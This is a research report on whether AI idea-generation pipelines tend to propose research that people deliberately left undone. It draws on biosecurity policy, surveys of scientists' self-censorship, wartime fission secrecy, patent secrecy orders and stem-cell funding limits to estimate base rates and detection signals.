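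The questions under the 2014 pause were a small part of the published research of this general type. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that used gain-of-function or loss-of-function methods, which add abilities to a pathogen or remove them. More papers involved loss of function than gain of function, and many involved both. About 24% of the papers concerned vaccine development.

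CSET also found that researchers cannot always predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen more or less dangerous. Both kinds of experiment use the same procedures, so rules against one tend to restrict the other. A moratorium on a few dangerous experiments may therefore also create gaps in related, harmless research, because funders or cautious researchers drop those studies too.

The rules in force in 2026 are broader than the 2014 pause, which concerned three groups of viruses. The U.S. government's July policy covers any biological agent. It applies to research that could seriously harm society and could lead to any of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a study that aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it. If a study has only a potential to produce one, they may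 fund it after an independent body has reviewed it and advised that it falls outside the prohibited category.

At first, the restriction was wider than that in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a late-July notice, kept on hold every project already flagged as potentially dangerous until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy. The number of projects on hold is only roughly known. In the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), 40 organisations objected to the suspension of "dozens of grants" under the executive order that led to the policy. The society has criticised the restrictions, so it has no obvious reason to understate that number. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, the society also considers experiments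 that raise safety concerns "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function research.

The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. This ban adds little to the count of deliberate gaps, because researchers can still do the same studies elsewhere.

### What scientists avoid

Self-censorship looks much more common than official restriction, at least in surveys. Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 researchers in depth and asked them to recall times when they had suppressed an inquiry. The researchers came from seven fields, ranging from neuroscience and genetics to sociology and computer science, according to HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research*. Half of them felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules, CBS News reported. Several avoided research on dogs or other higher mammals because they feared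 animal-rights activists. But asking people to recall such occasions naturally brings them up, and Merz said the study was not designed to measure how common the constraints were.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examines how scientists responded to a political controversy over their NIH grants. In 2003, members of Congress attacked several grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour, and a list of more than 250 grants then circulated. NIH defended all of them and nobody lost funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant titles and abstracts. Another 7% said they had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

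The 17% is the figure closest to a rate of deliberate gaps, and it represents about 14 people. They came from a group that politicians and activists had singled out, so the share among scientists in general was probably lower. Scientists who changed only their wording mostly continued the same research. One of them said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". If they also use such wording in published papers, it may make topics they studied look unexplored.

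In psychology, the reluctance extends to stating a belief. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions their colleagues considered taboo. They chose ten, mostly about sex differences, race, and bias in universities, and surveyed professors about them. Of the 4,603 invited, 470 took part. For each conclusion, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true or false, how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting, and whether scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

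Almost all the professors worried about social penalties if they spoke openly, and those with tenure worried as much as those without. Professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true reported more self-censorship. Yet most objected to using moral concerns as a reason to suppress research. Only about 10% of those invited took part. They closely resembled the wider group in age, gender, rank and politics, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a survey on topics people keep quiet about will not be perfectly representative.

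The survey mainly measured willingness to speak, and a professor who stays silent at a conference may still publish on the subject. Smaller shares of professors report actual penalties. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a survey of American faculty in which 4% to 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research.

None of these percentages is a share of topics, because one person's decision leaves a gap only if nobody else takes up the question. Suppose 100 researchers could each study 50 questions that no one else is working on, for a total of 5,000. If 17 researchers each drop one, 17% of researchers have censored themselves, but only 0.34% of the questions go unstudied. If all 100 instead avoid the same question and study everything else, every researcher has censored themselves, but there is only one deliberate gap.

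A survey could estimate the base rate more accurately by asking researchers which questions they had seriously considered, which of those they had dropped and why, and whether anyone else had since answered the dropped ones. None of these studies did that.

### Sensitive work that still appears

Scientists publish a good deal even in subjects where publication could do harm. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 for signs of dual-use research, meaning research with a legitimate purpose that someone could also misuse. A keyword filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

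They flagged 232 papers. If the other filtered papers are similar, about 550 would be flagged in total, or 1% of all the preprints. This estimate is rough, since no human experts checked the scores on a large scale. On 9 of the 17 criteria, repeated runs of GPT-4.1 agreed too little to support even exploratory conclusions. A second model, gpt-oss, rated the filtered papers as much less concerning, with an average score of 0.19 compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A flagged paper also isn't necessarily dangerous. It may describe how a virus infects a new species because doctors need to know.

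Still, a sensitive subject is a poor sign on its own that researchers have left a question alone. Nobody can tell from preprints how many papers biologists held back, so the rates here are hypothetical. If biologists withheld one sensitive paper for every one they posted, the withheld papers would make up about 1% of all papers, posted and withheld. They would have to withhold ten for every sensitive paper they posted to bring that share to 9%.

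### A working range

For a pipeline that proposes serious research projects across many fields in peacetime, a reasonable base rate for deliberate gaps is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The lower end is close to the rate of new secrecy orders in quiet years and leaves out every other kind of restraint. The upper end is roughly the rate we would see if funders in every field halted projects about as often as NIAID did in 2014, or if scientists in every field held back about as much sensitive work as biologists post. Both ends are judgements, because none of the sources counted literature gaps.

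The range is wide enough to cover a fair number of topics that scientists avoided without saying so. If they quietly avoided nine projects for every one under a secrecy order, a rate of 1 in 5,000 would become 1 in 500. The rate should be below 1 in 10,000 for a program that treats every unconnected pair of concepts as a gap.

However, a single average will be wrong for most pipelines because restrictions are concentrated in certain fields. Deliberate gaps may be extremely rare in a field with no restricted areas, but they could be the majority among proposals to make dangerous pathogens more transmissible. The wartime figure of 1 in 25 was an average over all technologies, so the rate in radar or cryptography was presumably much higher. Rates can also change quickly, as the share of inventions under secrecy orders did between October and Christmas 1945. An auditor should therefore estimate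 a separate rate for each field a pipeline covers and revise it when the rules change.

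## Calculating whether high scores favour deliberate gaps

Most pipelines look for ideas that are practical and important as well as new. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) reproduce the prompts they used to run several systems. The AI Scientist is prompted to consider a proposal's "quality, novelty, and feasibility", and Google's Co-Scientist is prompted to rank ideas by novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. Some developers also train models for this combination. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with the unweighted average of its scores for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance to the problem.

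If high scores favour deliberate gaps, this combination is probably the cause, because novelty alone does little to distinguish one gap from another, though it does distinguish gaps from familiar ideas.

### The argument for a bias

An intractable gap should score low for feasibility, and a gap that nobody values should score low for impact. A neglected gap could get any score. But researchers and governments seldom bother to stop work that would fail or wouldn't matter. When they stop work on a topic because it would succeed and matter, an idea on that topic can score high for novelty, feasibility and impact all at once.

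Some known deliberate gaps involved work that people had already judged worthwhile. NIAID had judged the projects affected by the 2014 pause worth funding. Inventors whose patent applications were placed under secrecy orders had worked out their inventions in enough detail to describe them, and thought them worth protecting.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the risk in their own generator, described in *The Alien Space of Science*. Their program learns which concepts tend to occur together in papers (coherence) and which combinations existing groups of researchers have the background to propose (availability). It then looks for combinations with high coherence and low availability. They warn that low availability does not show whether nobody thought of a combination or researchers avoid it for ethical or safety reasons. In fields with potential for misuse, they add, the search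 could find the combinations that researchers avoid. They therefore apply the method only to low-risk literatures, and tested it on papers about language models.

The argument works less well for precautionary halts. Mirror life would probably score low for feasibility because it is so far off, and low for impact because it promises few benefits. Topics that researchers avoid to protect their careers may be no more feasible than any others. The bias should therefore be strongest where people stopped work they already knew how to do.

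### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a pipeline considers 100,000 literature gaps, of which 50 are deliberate. This base rate of 1 in 2,000 is within the working range. The pass rate for each kind of gap, deliberate or not, is the share that scores high enough for the pipeline to keep.

| Kind of gap | Number | Pass rate | Number that pass | Share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
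| Deliberate | 50 | 40% | 20 | 0.54% |
| Neglected | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 53.8% |
| Intractable | 30,000 | 4% | 1,200 | 32.3% |
| Low value | 49,950 | 1% | about 500 | 13.4% |
| All | 100,000 | 3.7% | about 3,720 | 100% |

Deliberate gaps make up 0.05% of the candidates and 0.54% of the ideas that pass, so the enrichment is about 11. The same figure comes from the pass rates:

enrichment = pass rate of deliberate gaps ÷ pass rate of all candidates = 40% ÷ 3.72% ≈ 10.8

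The base rate of deliberate gaps hardly affects the enrichment, but it largely determines how often a pipeline runs into them. With 10 deliberate gaps instead of 50, and low-value gaps replacing the other 40, the enrichment is still 10.8 and about one accepted idea in 930 falls in a deliberate gap. With 1,000 deliberate gaps, the enrichment is 9.8 and about one in ten does.

The bias reverses if fewer than 3.7% of deliberate gaps pass, because the other gaps then pass more often on average. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

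| Change to the example | Deliberate share of accepted ideas | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54% | 10.8 |
| Half of all decisions are random, with the same overall pass rate | 0.29% | 5.9 |
| Low-value gaps pass at 10% | 0.24% | 4.9 |
| Intractable gaps pass at 20% | 0.23% | 4.7 |
| Deliberate gaps pass at 10%, like neglected ones | 0.13% | 2.7 |
| Deliberate gaps pass at 3% | 0.04% | 0.8 |

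The enrichment is 2.7 even when deliberate and neglected gaps pass equally often, because both pass more often than the intractable and low-value gaps that make up most of the pool. An enrichment above 1 therefore doesn't prove that a pipeline passes deliberate gaps more often than the neglected ones it is meant to find. An auditor should also compare those two pass rates.

The enrichment also depends on which candidates the auditor counts. Suppose the pipeline had also generated 100,000 ideas that other researchers had already studied, and the novelty check had rejected them all. The same 3,720 ideas would pass, but deliberate gaps would be 0.025% of the candidates, so their enrichment would double to about 22. The enrichment for neglected gaps would also double.

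### Evidence on the pass rates

No published study appears to have measured how often deliberate gaps pass, or whether they make up a larger share of high-scoring ideas than of all candidates. Dividing one share by the other would be routine, but it requires a list of deliberate gaps, which nobody has. Artiles and colleagues used the same ratio to test whether scores built only from papers published before 2025 could pick out combinations of three concepts that appeared in 2025 papers. When they ranked 1.14 million combinations by coherence alone, the top 10,000 contained 762 of the 2,424 that appeared, 36 times as many as expected by chance.

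Their test also suggests how the bias could shrink. It counts a combination as a success only if researchers later published it, so a deliberate gap would usually count as a failure. Developers who tune a scorer on later publications may therefore train it to give low scores to whatever researchers avoid, even if the training data doesn't include their reasons.

Inspecting a few accepted ideas would not show whether high scores favour deliberate gaps. In the example, a sample of 200 accepted ideas would contain about one deliberate gap on average, with a 34% chance of containing none. Scoring each idea more carefully would not help, because enrichment is a property of the whole batch. Ding and colleagues make the same point about diversity, arguing that a thousand ideas can each score as novel and still repeat a handful of templates, which scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal.

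Better evidence on the judges' accuracy suggests that an enrichment of 11 is too high for many current systems. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The researchers then tested whether automated judges could identify which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. All the standard novelty measures performed near chance. A model with web search agreed with the scientists on feasibility only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter this noisy would pass different kinds of gap at similar rates, so the enrichment would fall towards 1.

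But judges can improve. After Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings, its biology version reached 69% for novelty and 62% for feasibility. In a separate set of conference reviews, human reviewers agreed with each other about 61% of the time. If the selection argument is right, better judges of feasibility and impact would increase the enrichment by removing more of the intractable and low-value gaps while leaving the deliberate ones.

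Many ideas that don't work also seem to pass early scoring. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers carried out both human and model ideas. Between proposal and result, overall ratings fell by 1.98 points for the model ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. Effectiveness ratings fell by 1.88 points for the model ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. If those model ideas are typical, intractable gaps pass more often than the 4% in the example, and the enrichment is lower.

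Low-value gaps may be just as common as the example assumes. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers from January to August 2026. Experts reviewed proposals without knowing their source, and those that shared no idea with any human paper fared worst. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The study's four fields were all in computing, where restricted areas are probably rare, so the result is better evidence about neglected and low-value gaps than about deliberate ones.

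Requiring both novelty and feasibility could still favour deliberate gaps, because systems seem to have trouble producing ideas with both. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had language models give ideas from five systems scores out of 10. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, The AI Scientist averaged 4.7 for originality and 7.9 for feasibility, while a system that other researchers had prompted to be bold averaged 7.2 and 4.4. If few ordinary ideas score high on both, a deliberate gap that does would have little competition. However, these averages compare systems, and ideas from a single system may not show the same trade-off.

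### How far generators move from familiar work

A pipeline can only select ideas that its generator proposes, and generators tend to stay close to the papers they start from. This is the strongest evidence against deliberate gaps being a large problem in practice.

Tang and Yang tested this on 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine and physics to sociology. They gave each system five related papers from one area and asked for a new idea. They used five frameworks and five language models. One framework was a single prompt without any search. The other four could search for more papers, but only among those available when the starting papers appeared. Of 232,800 runs, 219,655 produced a usable idea.

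They then used embeddings to measure the distance between each idea and the average position of its five starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for the ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The difference was statistically significant in all 12 fields. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method.

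This evidence bears on how many of the candidates are deliberate gaps, not on the enrichment. Suppose the generator in the example produced half as many deliberate gaps, 25 among the 100,000 candidates. About 10 would pass, making up 0.27% of the accepted ideas instead of 0.54%, but the enrichment would still be about 11.

An idea close to published papers can also fall in a restricted area, because many restricted experiments would apply a known method to a known question. A generator that starts from papers on the edge of a moratorium could propose a restricted experiment by making one small change. Tang and Yang did not label any ideas as restricted, so their data cannot show how often this happened.

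Their comparison has other limits. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers only for a technique and study a different subject, which would raise the human average distance. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest. But size doesn't seem to explain the result, since ideas from GPT-5.4 had an average distance of 0.289, while those from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.337.

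Another study suggests that models may reach some deliberate gaps more often than people do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Another model then labelled the motivation of every idea, human or generated. Connecting separate literatures, methods or lines of evidence was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the generated ones, depending on the model.

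Mirror life is a missing connection of this kind, between mirror-image chemistry and synthetic cells. A generator that proposes such connections four or five times as often as researchers do would find more deliberate gaps of that type, even if every idea stayed close to its sources. Proposing more connections wouldn't lead it to a restricted experiment within a single subject, such as making a known virus more transmissible. Chen and colleagues compared only single attempts at each idea. Their human ideas all came from published papers, which excluded work that people chose to drop or withhold.

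Newer models have not clearly lost these tendencies. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the references of 152 conference papers, and the agent formed 78.4% of its ideas mainly by combining elements of those references. Evidence on models that reason at length before answering is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that such models covered a wider range of hypotheses than models that answer directly. Chen and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning made their ideas less varied in type.

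Developers can also train a generator to propose less familiar ideas. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a reference proposal for originality in 2.5% of comparisons. After Kargupta and colleagues trained a model of that size with their combined reward and let it search, debate and challenge assumptions, it won 56.3%. Artiles and colleagues' sampler produced 300 ideas with the variety of about 225 completely distinct ones, compared with about 57 for 300 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a pipeline is safe because older generators tended to propose familiar ideas.

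### Announced and quiet restrictions

Publicly restricting research tends to prompt publications about it. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that research programmes on dangerous new pathogens need ethical scrutiny. When the US government paused funding that October, it also began a public review. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* how the National Institutes of Health then hired their firm to assess the risks and benefits of the research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later based calculations on that assessment. All of these works discuss halted experiments, though none reports one.

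This commentary can make a restricted topic look crowded on both distance scores and the density-based measures that the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes.

More exact checks would remove some of this accidental protection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims of the same type in earlier papers. Claims about the problem have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1. Suppose a proposal makes one claim each about its problem, result and method, and published commentary fully covers the problem but nothing else. In simplified form:

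novelty = 1 − 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.56

A paper reporting the experiment would cover all three claims and reduce the score to 0. ClaimNov leaves the final decision to a language model that receives the claims and their matches. In tests, ClaimNov kept 91 of 100 novel proposals after the researchers added one contribution from an earlier paper to each. It would probably also keep many proposals whose problem had appeared only in warnings.

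Quiet restrictions, such as classification and self-censorship, usually produce no commentary. Systems such as *SafeScientist* (2025) can stop some recognised hazards, but a model is less likely to refuse an idea that nobody has publicly called dangerous. Any bias should therefore affect quiet restrictions most.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 deliberate gaps in the example are under announced restrictions, and that commentary and refusals cut their pass rate to 3%. The other 30 are quiet and still pass at 40%. The enrichment is then 0.8 for the announced gaps and 10.8 for the quiet ones. An auditor who looked only at the combined figure, 6.8, would miss this difference, and one who tested only well-known moratoria would conclude that the pipeline had no bias.

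High scores are less likely to favour deliberate gaps when secrecy covers a whole field. Withholding the closest papers makes an idea look newer, but it also hides evidence that the idea would work. Kargupta and colleagues base their feasibility score on retrieved literature, so a lack of published precedents could lower a proposal's feasibility score enough to offset its gain in novelty. Yu and colleagues exclude an idea from their novelty results if the search returns no eligible paper. The deliberate gaps most likely to score highly are therefore narrow ones that researchers quietly avoid while still publishing on closely related topics.

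### A small share can carry most of the harm

Only 20 of the 3,720 accepted ideas in the example are deliberate gaps, but a small share of ideas can account for most of the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary accepted idea has an expected harm of 1 unit and a deliberate gap averages 1,000. The 20 deliberate gaps would then make up 0.54% of the accepted ideas but 84% of the expected harm.

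Research on dangerous pathogens can pose a serious risk even when the probability of harm is low. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby that each year of such work in one high-containment laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the upper figures gives 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the lower ones gives 200, although the analysis quotes a lower bound of 2,000.

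Other experts put the risk far lower. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who worked on H5N1 bird flu, used similar accident data but allowed for the special precautions in that work. He estimated one laboratory-made pandemic every 33 billion years.

These estimates are for laboratories doing the work, and a proposal adds to the risk only if it makes the work more likely. Many deliberate gaps involve nothing comparable to a pandemic. A pipeline that rediscovers a trade secret may cost a company money, and one that studies a topic psychologists avoid may cause only an argument. An auditor should therefore estimate harm separately for each restricted area rather than use the enrichment or the share of accepted ideas as a substitute.

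## Reading the publication record for signs of a deliberate stop

A pipeline that will sometimes propose deliberate gaps needs a way to recognise them, and the most readily available evidence is the literature it has already searched to check whether an idea is new. That literature could also show whether people used to publish on a question and then stopped. Historians and economists have described the traces left by several past halts, although some of those traces appeared only after the halt had ended.

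### Fission research goes quiet

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission. The physicist Leo Szilard had feared since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard then tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on the subject.

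In March 1939, Szilard's circle circulated a plan under which authors would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, a group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers, and the physicists at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to delay theirs.

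Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. In a telegram, they called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because a news service had already reported related American results. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact, and worried about losing credit and funding if others published first. They submitted their next result in April, and Columbia released its papers. The French result prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

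Readers of the journals would have noticed almost nothing of this failed attempt, since it delayed the Columbia papers only briefly. Fission remained a busy and very public subject. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. When the Princeton physicist Louis Turner reviewed the field in January 1940, he had nearly 100 papers to cite from the year since the discovery.

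Publication on fission stopped in stages. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold papers after war broke out in September 1939, while American and Soviet journals kept publishing. In February 1940, Szilard withheld a long paper, and he later persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Enrico Fermi, who disliked secrecy, agreed under pressure to withhold a measurement that affected whether a reactor could work. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong, and turned to a much scarcer material that they never got enough of.

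In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit turned these private decisions into a system. As chair of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, he asked journal editors to send the subcommittee any paper on fission before printing it. The members passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones, and let only a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to Weart, the arrangement covered all American fission research within a few weeks, and physicists ran it without government participation.

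In 1946, the *Physical Review* printed papers on plutonium that carried submission dates from 1941. Those dates are much better evidence of a deliberate gap than the drop in 1940, because they prove that somebody had an answer and withheld it, but outsiders could not see them until 1946.

### Flerov's inference

At least one reader noticed the drop during the war and drew the right conclusion. Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. The New York Review of Books, drawing on the historian David Holloway, recounts that Flerov found no new nuclear physics papers in American journals and concluded that there must be a secret project. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to a physics magazine, adds that the British and German journals he checked did not mention fission either. In April 1942, Flerov wrote to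 Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Chance could not explain the lack of fission papers, because a field that had produced nearly 100 in a year should have produced about 50 in six months, not zero. Flerov also knew that the subject was neither exhausted nor a dead end. The remaining explanations were that the work was secret or that physicists were too busy with other war work to study fission.

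The second explanation applied to the Soviet Union itself. The New York Review of Books notes that Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Holloway describes a Soviet paper on chain reactions that went unpublished because Germany invaded. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would probably have inferred a secret bomb project that did not yet exist.

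Readers can also infer little from silence about how far the hidden work has progressed. German physicists were withholding papers too, but according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, Soviet scientists who went to Germany in 1945 found that the German project had not advanced very far.

Flerov's letter probably didn't change much on its own. The Nuclear Museum considers it unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Igor Kurchatov, Flerov's former supervisor, had not replied to an earlier letter. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. Flerov had correctly suspected the project a year earlier because of the missing papers, but the government seems to have acted on espionage. An auditor could likewise treat a sudden stop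 in publication as a reason to look for other evidence.

### Wartime patents

Fission is a single case, and people remember it partly because Flerov was right. The wartime secrecy orders on American patents provide thousands of cases, which can be compared with inventions that stayed public. Gross used agency archives to identify 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The main analysis leaves out patents from the atomic bomb project, which the government treated differently.

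Secret inventions later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year, presumably because officials had picked out important ones. Comparing them with all other patents would therefore be misleading, so Gross also compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had evaluated for secrecy but decided to leave open. If a pattern appears among the secret patents but not in this group, secrecy itself is the likelier cause.

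Most secrecy orders still in force ended together in November 1945, so an application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Secret applications filed in 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than others of the same class and year. There was no clear difference for those filed in 1945.

**Firms moved away from affected technologies.** Gross studied companies and other patent owners that had patented in a technology before the war and received at least one secrecy order in it. For every extra 10 percentage points of their wartime applications under secrecy, they were about 2.7 points less likely to patent in that technology at all in 1946–1950. The effect was 3.0 points in 1951–1955 and 2.5 points in 1956–1960, long after most of the orders had ended. The effect came mainly from small owners and those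 without contracts in the government's wartime research programme. The contractors, who had a customer for secret work, showed no clear change.

These owners may have stopped inventing in the affected areas, or kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Both would look the same in a literature search, but Gross leans towards a real fall in research, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large firms.

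**The longer an invention stayed secret, the fewer inventors built on it.** Among patents from owners without research contracts, secret ones filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, relative to open patents of the same class and year. Patents that officials had evaluated but left open showed no such trend. Contractors' patents didn't either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

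The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and faded in later ones. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, since inventors eventually returned to the ideas. Citation records began only in 1947, so they cannot show what happened during the war.

**Words from secret patents spread late.** Gross found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. Relative to words from open patents, words from secret patents did not become more common in the text of other patents until 1945. Their use then jumped and stayed higher until at least 1955. Their use also jumped in Google's collection of scanned books, but words from patents that officials had evaluated and left open showed no such increase there.

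The chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues also had a gap. The 1944 and 1946 editions listed almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents, but about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated. By 1949 this difference had disappeared.

Vocabulary is therefore good evidence that secrecy kept ideas out of print, but a pipeline could not have used it during the war. A program needs a list of words to check which ones are missing, and Gross got that list from patents that the government later released.

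Counting patents across a whole class would not have helped much in detecting wartime secrecy. Officials placed 45% of wartime cryptography applications and 38% of radar applications under secrecy orders, counting only applications that eventually became patents. The classes with the highest rates of secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after the war, so a program that compared patenting in the 1930s and 1950s would have detected growth.

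### Missing follow-up to public work

Follow-up work on a secret invention is hard to study while the invention remains secret, because nobody can cite it. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) instead studied the public patents that secret patents had cited. They started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders and later became public.

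Suppose patent A had three citations by 1985, when a newer patent that built on it came under a secrecy order. The researchers would compare A with patent B, which had the same technology class, filing year and number of citations by 1985, but the newer patent that built on B stayed public. They would then count the later citations to A and B. If inventors learn from one another's patents, A should receive fewer later citations than B, because the secrecy order keeps inventors from learning from the patent that built on A.

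The main comparison covered 505 affected patents and 1,244 matched ones. It included only secrecy orders that lasted at least three years, because the patent office did not then publish applications until it granted them, so even ordinary applications usually stayed secret for about two years. The affected patents received 41% fewer citations while the order was in force. The shortfall was 45% when citations were counted until five years after the secret patent was published, so inventors had not caught up. A statistical model better suited to counts gave smaller reductions of 29% and 33%.

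Two checks support the result. Orders lasting less than a year, which delayed no publication, had no detectable effect. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also counted later patents with similar text, whether or not they cited the original, and found about 24% fewer during the secrecy period. The fall in citations was at least as large among other patent owners as among military research contractors, who might have known to keep quiet about sensitive inventions.

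This sign would be more useful to a pipeline than late vocabulary because the older patent and its shortage of successors are both public throughout. But it works only for large groups of patents. While the orders were in force, affected patents averaged 2.3 citations and matched ones 3.7, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 6.0. Many patents that nobody had suppressed also had few citations or none. If a program flagged every promising patent whose citations stopped, nearly all of its warnings would be false. The researchers could identify the affected patents only because the government had since released the ones that cited them.

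### Work that moves to another country

Secrecy orders bind everyone who knows about the invention. A funding limit is weaker because scientists can look for other money or for colleagues abroad, and it may affect the number of papers less than it affects who publishes them.

In August 2001, the US government restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private and state funding remained legal. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by following papers that cited 16 core articles on these cells. For comparison, they followed papers that cited 51 core articles on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. In simplified form, their comparison was

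relative US output = (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for stem cells) ÷ (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for RNA interference)

In a made-up example, American and foreign scientists each publish 100 stem cell papers before the policy. Afterwards the Americans publish 120 and the others 300, so the ratio of American to foreign papers falls from 1 to 0.4. If the same ratio for RNA interference doesn't change, relative US output in stem cells is 0.4, or 60% below what we would expect. The American count still rose, so a program that looked only for falling counts would miss the shortfall.

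Furman and colleagues estimated that American follow-on work was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a difference. The shortfall began before the August announcement could have affected many papers. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists were already uncertain about future funding after the presidential election of 2000. A stop may therefore begin before its official date, so a program that looks only for a change after that date may underestimate the effect.

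Research output almost fully recovered after 2003 at the top 25 universities, which found it easier to raise private money, but only partly at other American institutions. Papers written only by Americans fell more than those written with foreign colleagues, which dropped in 2001 and then returned to the expected level.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the overall amount of American work. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their 31% share of other stem cell research.

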